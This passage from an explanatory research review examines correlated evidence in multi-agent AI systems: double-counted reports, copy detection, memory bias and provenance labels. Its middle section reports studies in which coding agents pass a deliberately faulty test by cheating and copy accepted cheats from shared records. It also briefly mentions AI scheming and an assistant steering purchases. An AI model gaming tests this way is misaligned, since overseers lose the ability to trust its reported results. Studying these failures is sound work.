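Allowing for the correlation brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. But the figure of 0.719 came from the separate set of 100 companies, and the correction worked on the other 300 without further adjustment.

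Agents built on the same model can also share errors when they read different sources. If the model misunderstands how a certain kind of loan works, it may misjudge that loan in every company's accounts. Combining the reports would average out errors specific to each company's accounts, but not this shared one. Bara's experiment showed little sign of this problem. Treating reports on 16 different memos as independent gave nearly the right coverage, so the model's mistakes apparently depended on the numbers in each memo. Errors are more likely to recur across sources when the questions draw more on a model's general knowledge.

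Agents can also share an assumption without sharing any data. In an example from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an AI agent writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Taken as independent, the papers make scheming look unlikely. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the true probability of scheming is much higher.

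Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even after the researchers accounted for who had made each model.

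Researchers have found similar overlap in panels of models that judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes by the discount formula. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would have been expected in the whole test. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a panel of 21 was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

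These judges all assessed the same items, so part of the overlap could come from items that are hard for any model. Either way, someone counting the votes would be overconfident. Letting agents confer can increase the overlap. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents were often more likely to succeed or fail together when they debated or passed answers along a chain than when they worked separately.

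### Similar wording as a sign of a common source

Some systems try to avoid double counting by merging reports that look alike. Bara tested one such method, which converts each report's written explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups reports with similar lists and counts each group as one report.

For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. A program then replaced each report's explanation with stock text and left its revenue estimate unchanged. The four explanations resembled each other in half of the conditions and differed in the other half.

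Making the explanations differ increased the number of groups by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four increased it by 0.040, which could be due to chance. The method therefore detected how the reports were written and almost nothing about where they came from. Coverage was 12.5 points lower when reports on one memo had different explanations than when the same reports had similar ones.

The method merges two reports when their similarity reaches a cutoff. At the cutoff Bara chose using separate data, it wrongly merged 62% of similar-looking pairs from different memos and failed to merge 85% of different-looking pairs from the same memo. No other cutoff would have brought both error rates below 84%.

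Bara made this test deliberately hard by removing any natural connection between a report's wording and its source. Real copies often look alike. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a standard detector of near-identical text on 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The detector also detected 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the credit and trimming the text, but none of the 200 articles that they had a language model reword.

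Metales and colleagues then tried a second detector, which flags an article as a copy if more than 60% of its names, dates, figures and quotations also appear in an earlier article on the same subject. It caught 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

But it recognised only 17% of 63 real articles that shared a source with another article. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release usually add names and figures. Some of those additions may be new evidence, and then it would also be a mistake to treat the article as just a copy.

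If a system accepts any claim that appears to have two sources, a single missed copy can be enough for it to accept a lie. Suppose someone publishes a lie along with ten lightly edited copies, and the detector catches each copy with probability 92%. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Publishing more copies raises that chance.

Detecting copied articles can help a language model judge claims, even when the detection is imperfect. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and asked phi4, an open model, which claims to accept for training another model. When phi4 saw every article, it accepted 57–67% of the lies, depending on the type of copying. When it saw only one article from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of copied lies, 14% of reworded ones, and 34% of those reworded with invented details. It also accepted only 2.4 percentage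 points fewer true claims. The researchers say that outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other remain an open problem.

### Weighing reports when the source is known

Language models may misjudge reports even when told that the reports share a source. In another experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical ones. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story lowered this only to 82%, which was not a significant change.

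Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, overreacted to the same note. It accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report but none after three reports with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. Since three copies of a report are at least as informative as one, the model seems to have treated the note as a warning that the claim was false.

The correct answer lies between counting every report in full and counting each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses puzzles where that answer can be calculated exactly. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers told the models how strongly reports from the same source were related. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and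 how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave them.

| Correlation between reports | Exact value | Discount formula | Weight given by Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The discount formula is slightly too generous in the middle rows because it assumes normally distributed errors, but these reports are either right or wrong. Haiku gave the reports too much weight at every level. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 puzzles.

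The researchers also tried the common remedy of telling the models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were exact copies, this reduced Haiku's typical error from 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent despite their common label, it raised Opus's and Sol's typical error from almost zero to 21 points, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence. A developer would have to know both how dependent the reports are and how the model already weighs them to predict whether the instruction will help.

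A related problem arises in sensor networks. Suppose sensor A sends its estimate to sensor B, which combines it with its own measurement and sends the result back. If A treats the reply as wholly new, it counts its own measurement twice and becomes too certain. McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa (2003), in *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network*, call this reuse of information *data incest*. *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare* (2005) examines how variable delays between sensors cause data incest and uses a map of those delays to manage it.

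In *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) applied the idea to online ratings, where each person may be influenced by earlier ratings that already reflect one another. They identified exactly which communication patterns allow a system to remove the double counting, and designed an algorithm to do it.

A system of AI agents could keep a similar map of which documents and which other agents' messages each agent read. The map would help identify reports that come from the same evidence, though Bara didn't test this with a claim that passes through a chain of agents. It would miss any common source that nobody recorded, such as a group of customers sampled in two datasets. And if a system gives independent reports more weight, the people who run the agents have a reason to hide where the reports came from.

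## Agents that learn from records of other agents' work

Knowing which agent produced a piece of work doesn't help much if the check that approved it was faulty. Teams of coding agents often share a record of finished submissions, in which those that passed the automated tests are labeled "accepted". An agent reading the record may take this label to mean that the code is good. If one of the tests is wrong, the label shows only that the code passed a faulty test.

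In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid (not the Vaid who simulated hospital models) studied how agents respond to such a record. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

### A test that only a cheat can pass

The programming problems came from the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* (2025). Each problem had one test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it and any pass implied cheating. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the fault. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and most of them used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

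Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the previous round's code. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures probably overstate the effect of seeing the cheat. The teams were also told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In a follow-up with no examples to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told this, and 4 of 68 did when they weren't. Teammates also worked on the same problem, which is a form of confounding, because a problem that tempted one of them to cheat may have tempted the others too.

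A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid decided how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat still had a large effect. Tian and Pearl's lower bound, applied to these rates, implies that the cheat in the record induced at least 54% of the cheating by gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw it, and at least about 90% of the cheating by gpt-4.1 agents that saw it. A company that later trained a model on the accepted code would count each of these cheating submissions as a separate success, although many existed only because of the first.

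### Changing the label or explaining the fault

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected, but they copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

A more careful check didn't stop cheating from spreading either. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better than labelling them.

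Vaid also tried adding explanations to a record that contained an accepted cheat. Without one, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated. A header stating that the record only described what teammates did, and was for information, lowered this to 80%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A note that the test was known to be faulty lowered it to 44%. Unlike the header, the note gave agents a reason to doubt that accepted code was good code. The note lowered cheating from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna.

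Warnings from honest teammates helped most when the cheat had no label. In one experiment, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record had accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

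### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by the end.

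Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may have causes other than the neighbours' cheating, because warnings and the choice of problem affect an agent and its neighbours alike. The problem clearly mattered, since all 3,055 agents on the second problem followed the rule, although their networks also contained a planted cheater.

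### Permission or a working method

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission to break the rule, or because correct code keeps failing and the record shows them code that works.

The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, since the code was identical and only its status changed. Some agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so Vaid also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe placed this activity on a scale from 0 (the model working alone) to 1 (the model told that cheating was allowed). The average was 0.49 when the cheat was labelled as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. The 95% intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that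 the label itself made the difference.

The effect of permission is easier to isolate when breaking the rule takes no skill. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models choose suppliers under a regulation that required certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much. Telling the models what had happened to other agents, such as being fined or escaping an audit, produced large failures to comply, as did pressure from managers. Any model could have picked a cheaper vendor without being shown how, so the information about other agents must have mattered for some reason other than teaching a method.

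But permission can't easily explain why most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat marked as rejected in the record. Lone agents also cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing a working cheat with no author or label, compared with 4 of 60 without it. Naming an accepted teammate as its author made no further difference. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The failures were evidence that honest code wouldn't pass, but they didn't show the agents an accepted cheat or a way to cheat.

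Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. Correcting the labels removes the apparent permission, but anyone who can read the record can still find the method in it.

### The model that reported the fault

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It probably could have cheated, because it recognised what was wrong, and *ImpossibleBench* had found that stronger models generally cheated more on problems of this kind.

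In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then gave the models' code to other agents as examples. With code from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52–85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15–17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in under 1%. The researchers caution that a low rate can mean that a model failed to recognise or reproduce the cheat.

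Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. On hard problems, cheating sometimes persisted after the original cheater had left, and in one case it became more common as the justifications for the code became more persuasive. Having the agents review their own code, or adding a separate reviewer, reduced the number of cheats that got through, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

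### How a result becomes a lesson

Cheating can carry over to later work. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose record was empty both times. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The notes passed on little of the cheating, but other kinds of stored lessons can do more damage.

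Many agents have a *memory*, a store of past runs or lessons from which software retrieves entries that seem relevant to the current task. An answer marked correct on one task can become bad advice for others. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list certain projects with more than 100 stars on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The program that wrote lessons could see that the expected answer was "N/A". Its lesson advised answering "N/A" if no project passed the threshold, but gave no reliable way to check. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable projects existed, failing all eight attempts at each. A later version hid expected answers from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. It solved the three tasks every time, though it's unclear which change helped.

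Luck can mislead an agent even when every result is recorded correctly. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 language models on a choice between two tools, one of which had been clearly more reliable over hundreds of runs. After a run in which the better tool failed by chance, each model wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. The fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with that lesson in memory, and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead. In both cases they could see the full history of both tools, so the lesson gave them no new evidence.

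Six of the models accounted for most of the effect. It was much stronger when the history didn't include a statement that failures were independent. A recent failure could then reasonably suggest a lasting fault. Telling the lesson writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

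### Three false patterns in an agent's memory

Storing many runs reduces the influence of any one lucky result, but it can also create false patterns. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) defines three kinds, which a simulated household task can illustrate. In the task, an agent has to cool a tomato in the fridge and put it on a countertop.

- *Explicit confounding* has a common cause that the memory records. Agents on cooling tasks tend to visit the fridge early and also tend to succeed. A later agent might conclude that going to the fridge first leads to success on any task. In the data, the correlation between the two was 0.62, but it fell to 0.03 after accounting for the type of task.
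- *Unmeasured confounding* has a common cause that the memory doesn't record. Well-trained agents both search the room in a spiral and succeed more often. The memory contains the spirals and the successes but not the quality of the training, so the spiral gets the credit.
- *Collider bias* comes from selecting which runs to store or retrieve. A memory that favours short runs will contain many in which the agent found the tomato quickly, for instance on countertop 3.

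To see how selection misleads, suppose 100 runs all succeed, and the tomato is on countertop 3 in 30 of them. Those 30 runs are all short, but only 20 of the other 70 are. A memory that keeps only short runs then holds 50 successes, and the tomato is on countertop 3 in 60% of them, even though its location made no difference to whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers found 21,972 pairs of events that occurred together in past runs although neither caused the other. The runs covered household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The researchers placed these false patterns in agents' memories and measured how often agents relied on them, which they call the spurious reasoning ratio. The table shows results on household tasks for one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, with four memory systems. The accuracy figures are from the original tasks, without the planted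 patterns.

| Memory system | Accuracy | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate but also more likely to rely on a false pattern, and AriGraph scored highest on both measures. The researchers attribute this to retrieval, since a system that is good at finding relevant entries finds misleading ones the same way. Some of the increase in reliance on false patterns comes from the test's design, because an agent without a memory never sees the planted entries. The ratios therefore measure how vulnerable agents are when false patterns are present, not how often ordinary memories contain them.

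### What CAMEL changes at storage and retrieval

The same paper proposes a correction, CAMEL, which works on the lists of numbers that memory systems use to represent each entry's meaning. Nobody has to identify the common cause beforehand, because CAMEL looks for anything that all the entries from one step of a task share.

When CAMEL adds an entry to memory, it subtracts the average of the earlier entries made at the same step. In a simplified example, each entry has two numbers, the first reflecting where the agent is and the second what it did. An agent at the countertop stores (6, 1) and then produces (6, 4). Subtracting the earlier entry leaves (0, 3), which no longer reflects the location. A later search is then less likely to retrieve the entry merely because the agent is at a countertop again.

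CAMEL's storage rule also doesn't depend on whether the run succeeded. It keeps any entry that doesn't duplicate an existing one.

At retrieval, CAMEL deals with influences that change from one step to the next. It treats features that vary more between steps than within them as context. It then reorders the entries the memory system has retrieved, putting those least affected by these features first. This requires no extra calls to a language model.

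With A-Mem and Qwen on household tasks, CAMEL had these effects:

| Measure | A-Mem | A-Mem with CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| Reliance on a recorded common cause | 39.5% | 20.5% |
| Reliance on an unrecorded common cause | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliance on a selection effect | 33.2% | 14.8% |

Each kind of error fell by 18 or 19 points, and accuracy rose. But the agent still relied on patterns with an unrecorded cause more than 40% of the time. These patterns remain the hardest problem because the memory contains nothing to check them against.

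The method has gaps that may explain some of the remaining errors. The average starts at zero in every step, so the first entry goes into memory uncorrected, and a step with only one entry gets no correction. The language model also still sees the same entries after reordering. Because CAMEL recognises context by how it varies and doesn't test what it causes, it could suppress a shared fact that matters, such as a broken fridge, though the rise in accuracy suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in these tests. Attackers who knew how CAMEL worked could reduce accuracy by spreading false evidence thinly over many steps or by imitating a genuine causal chain, but accuracy stayed above that of an agent without memory.

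Agents also add to the memories they use, so mistakes can build up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when an agent retrieves a flawed run as an example, the flaw can affect its current work, which then enters the memory and influences later tasks.

### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

An agent can also learn by watching an expert whose actions depend on information the learner doesn't have. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the video game Pong. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. A learner that can't see the opponent sees only that centre shots usually score, and overrates them. The opponent's position is an unrecorded common cause of the shot and the point.

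A learner can also mistake something it does see for the reason behind an expert's action. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a robot's compass and how an expert steers the robot. The learner notices that the expert turns right when the compass points east and wrongly treats the compass as a guide to steering.

Mingxuan Li and colleagues respond by planning for the worst case that fits the demonstrations. Let *s* be what the learner can see, *x* a possible action and *P*(*x* | *s*) the share of the time that the expert chose *x* in that situation. The learner gives the action a cautious value:

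*Q*(*s*, *x*) = *P*(*x* | *s*) × (average reward after *x* + γ × expected value of the next situation) + (1 − *P*(*x* | *s*)) × (lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst situation).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The first part uses what happened when the expert chose *x*. The second part covers the times when the expert chose something else, perhaps for a reason hidden from the learner. The demonstrations don't show what *x* would have done then, so the learner assumes the worst possible outcome. The researchers prove that the action's true value, if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards, is never lower than this estimate.

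Ignoring later rewards, suppose a shot is worth 1 if it scores and 0 if it doesn't. The expert plays 20% of shots to the centre and scores with 90% of them, and plays the other 80% to a corner and scores with 60% of them. The centre has the higher average, but its cautious value is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for a corner, so the learner chooses a corner.

The researchers tested this on 12 Atari games. The expert was a trained program that saw the full screen in colour, while the learners saw it in greyscale, usually with parts hidden. The researchers compared the cautious learner with a standard one that used the same kind of demonstrations and another that practised by itself. Average scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's score.

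| Game | Expert | Standard learner, demonstrations | Standard learner, own practice | Cautious learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 282 | 237 | 980 |
| Average of 12 games | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

The cautious learner beat the standard learners in every game and beat the expert in seven. Some hidden details may have been distracting the expert. In Gopher, for example, the expert chased an animal as it moved underground. The learner did better by waiting near the middle and reacting when the animal came up.

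The conditions were favourable because the researchers mostly hid parts of the screen that a player didn't need to win. They also stopped training after a million steps, while the learner that practised alone usually needed about three million to start improving. The cautious formula favours the expert's most frequent move, which is sensible when the expert is good. But the comparison didn't include a learner that simply copied that move, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the worst-case reasoning.

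With a second, generally much stronger expert, the cautious learner's average fell to 0.55, mainly because the scale now compared it with better play. On that scale, the learner trained by the first expert would have scored 0.53. Boxing revealed a more basic limit, with the second expert scoring a perfect 100 and its learner scoring −16.9. This expert fought in the right half of the ring, which the learner couldn't see. The demonstrations contained no useful examples from the visible half, and assuming the worst about every untried move couldn't supply them. With the left half hidden instead, the learner also scored 100.

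## Proposals for labels that say what caused an agent's action

In many of these cases, someone knew the missing facts at the time. An assistant's operator knows which watch the assistant recommended, and a Moltbook agent's owner knows what instructions the agent received. Several groups have proposed labels that would pass such facts on to whoever receives an agent's message, order or report. Depending on the proposal, a label might state who is responsible for an agent, what steps led to an action, what supports a claim, or whether a person was present at a purchase.

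Most of the proposals rely on *digital signatures*. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the label's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these contents, but not that the contents are true.

Three of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Individuals submitted these three, and none is an adopted standard.

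### Who is responsible for the agent

The simplest label is an extra line in an email's header. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes two. "Agent-of" gives the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent, in a form that recipients can read. "Agent-attribution" contains data for software and can describe more complicated arrangements, such as one agent working for another. Recipients can tell from either line that an agent sent the message. If an agent starts a second agent, the responsible person's address should pass to the second agent.

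The sender fills in both lines, and the sender's email domain should sign them with DKIM, a system that mail providers already use. Recipients must check the signature and confirm that the responsible person's address belongs to the domain that signed. This prevents a spammer at one company from naming an employee of another as the agent's owner. But Chuang and Gustafsson, who both work at Google, call the label "simply a claim by the sender". An email without the label could still come from an agent. Their draft expires on 21 December 2026.

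An email address doesn't show what the person asked the agent to do. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, proposes a digital token that travels with a task and contains:

- the person who authorised the task, by name or by a code;
- the task in plain language, such as "Analyze Q1 sales data and report", along with limits on tools, data and network access;
- an identifier for the working session and an expiry time, by default 24 hours after issue;
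- a chain of *hops*, one for each time an agent takes on or passes on the work, with the agent's identifier, the time, what it intends to do and which earlier hop led to this one.

The system that issues the token fills in everything except the hops, which the agents add as they work. In the current version, the issuer signs every hop with its own key, so the signature proves that the issuer accepted the hop, but not that the agent wrote it.

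Each hop's signature also covers all the earlier hops, so if someone deletes the second hop in a chain of three, the third signature no longer matches. But deleting the third hop leaves two that still pass every check. An agent can also act without adding a hop. Dalugoda acknowledges both gaps and describes HDP as an evidence trail, not a way to enforce limits. A reference implementation exists, and the current draft expires on 4 February 2027.

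On Moltbook, such a token could have shown researchers the owner's instructions, which they could not see. It would work only if the owner was willing to disclose them. An owner who wanted a post to look spontaneous could write "take part in discussions" in the token and send the real instruction privately.

### Which steps led to the action

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing how data came about. PROV links pieces of data, the processes that use or produce them, and the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT adds AI agents, the tools they run, and each call to a language model, including the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.

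Software called Flowcept records most of this automatically. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around the language model, and Flowcept stores their inputs and outputs as the program runs.

The researchers applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an agent using the language model GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice informs the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The record lets an engineer trace a bad layer back to the prompt and scores behind it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development.

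Flowcept's records are more reliable than a form an agent fills in about itself, but an outsider still has to trust whoever stores them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such systems and found that their published descriptions, including PROV-AGENT's, report no signing or other protection against later changes.

Signing is central to the proposal by Bates (2026), in *Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)*, which would let one organisation check another's records. It relies on *hashes*, short codes computed from data that change if the data change. Every action gets a record called a node, which contains:

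- the time and the transaction that the action belongs to;
- the issuer who signs the node, the agent that acted and its version;
- the person or account that the agent acted for, if there was one;
- the type of action, such as a request or a decision, with hashes of its input or output;
- the identifiers of its *parents*, which are the earlier actions that led to it.

A node's identifier is a hash of its contents, including its parents' identifiers. Altering an old node therefore breaks the link from every later node. A node can have several parents, so an assistant that chooses a watch after reading a price list and a review can link its decision to both.

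The issuer, which might be the agent's operator or a separate audit service, fills in these fields. Bates intends the parent links to show what caused an action, but a link is only the issuer's statement that one action led to another, and doesn't establish that the second would have been different without the first. Someone who can't find a parent can't tell whether it is stored elsewhere, was withheld by the operator or was never written. Bates suggests publishing nodes in an independent log where this matters. The first draft had an expiry date of 11 November 2026.

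### How well supported a claim is

Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, proposes a label for claims that pass between different people's agents. The sender's side fills in the four fields of this "envelope": the claim's source, whether anyone has verified it, how confident the sender is, and how the recipient should handle it, for instance as a hypothesis to test. Liu recommends signing the envelope, which would prove who described the claim this way but not that the description is accurate. The framework is a preprint, and Liu's working system covers only agents that serve the same person.

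Liu also tested whether the envelope protects an agent from a false claim. The language model Claude Opus 5 answered 53 factual questions, chosen because it couldn't reliably answer them from memory. In some conditions, the prompt included a plausible wrong answer from another agent.

| What the model could use | Adopted the wrong answer without the envelope | With the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 54.2% | 49.5% |
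| Web search, full web pages and code | 4.2% | 1.4% |

Being able to check the claim mattered far more than the label. With search alone, the drop of 4.7 points was statistically significant in only one of Liu's two planned analyses. Adoption fell to 31.6% when the model had to commit to its own answer before seeing the wrong one, although this prompt also differed in length and wording. Liu treats all these results as exploratory because the model exceeded its allowance of tool calls in 15.5% of trials, above the planned limit of 5%.

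Labels can strongly influence agents. For example, coding agents copied a cheat more often because the record marked it as accepted. But labeling a claim "unverified" gives an agent a reason to check it without giving it a way to do so.

### Whether a person was present at the purchase

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make purchases by agents secure. It uses signed documents called *mandates*. A checkout mandate shows a merchant that the agent has permission to buy certain items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it has permission to pay. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes:

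- With a *human present*, the user sees the final basket and approves it. The signature on the final mandates comes from the user's side.
- With a *human not present*, the user approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The agent later fills the basket and signs for it with its own key. The merchant receives both documents and checks that the purchase is within the limits.

The agent drafts the mandates in both modes, but the screen where the user approves them must run on ordinary code without a language model. A merchant can therefore tell from the signatures whether the user approved the final basket or only the limits.

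A purchase can still be induced by the assistant even if the user approves it. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chat assistant persuaded readers to take sponsored books, and those readers could all have given genuine signatures approving the purchase.

AP2 can also fail to record an assistant's influence at all. If a shopper gets advice in a chat and then buys from the store's own website, the agent hasn't made the purchase, so no mandate is needed. AP2 therefore wouldn't label the unmarked visits that Iannelli and Ai found.

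AP2 has more institutional support than the other proposals. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in and proving identity. The alliance is developing payment specifications, with AP2 and work from Mastercard as an initial foundation.

### One purchase with the labels attached

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a GPS running watch under $200. The assistant suggests Model A and places the order after she approves. In this invented log entry, the store receives labels from five of the proposals.

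| Information | Entry | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | Customer 4471, a code that only the assistant's operator can match to a name | HDP |
| Task | "Find me a GPS running watch under $200" | HDP |
| Agent | Shopping assistant, version 12 | ATP |
| Earlier steps | A catalogue search, then a decision to suggest Model A | ATP |
| Language model | Its name, settings, prompt and response | PROV-AGENT |
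| Support for the advice | "Longest battery life under $200"; seller's page; unverified; moderate confidence; check before relying on it | Civilization Framework |
| Approval | The customer signed for the final basket | AP2 |

The entry records, for the store's ranking system, that the shopper already wanted a running watch but didn't name a model. It can't show whether the assistant induced her to buy Model A, because she might have found that watch by herself.

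To estimate the assistant's effect, the store would still need the alternatives, their action probabilities and a comparison group of similar shoppers who got a different response. Suppose 1,500 shoppers make the same request and the assistant chooses among three responses by lot:

| Assistant's response | Shoppers | Bought Model A | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests Model A | 500 | 200 | 40% |
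| Suggests a rival watch | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Suggests nothing | 500 | 75 | 15% |

Suggesting Model A raised its sales by 25 percentage points, from 15% to 40%, compared with suggesting nothing. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, the suggestion induced at least 1 − 15/40, or 62.5%, of the 200 purchases. Compared with suggesting a rival, the increase was 34 points and the lower bound is 85%, because suggesting the rival also drew away some people who would have bought Model A.

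The comparison group is especially hard to supply through labels on orders. The 425 shoppers who received no suggestion and didn't buy Model A placed no order for it that could be labeled, and neither did the 300 who saw the suggestion and turned it down. The operator would have to send the store a record of every request, whether or not it led to a sale.

None of the proposals has a core field for an action probability or a comparison group. Some could supply the alternatives. For example, PROV-AGENT would capture the list of suitable watches if the prompt contained it. An ATP decision can include a hash of the material behind it, but the store can't read the list from a hash.

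PROV-AGENT could also help recover the probability. A language model's output is often partly random, so an operator could run the stored prompt 1,000 times with the same settings and count how often it suggests Model A. This would work only if the same language model was still available and the prompt contained everything that influenced the choice. Recording the probability directly would be more reliable, and ATP allows extensions that add fields.

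### Proving origin and proving influence

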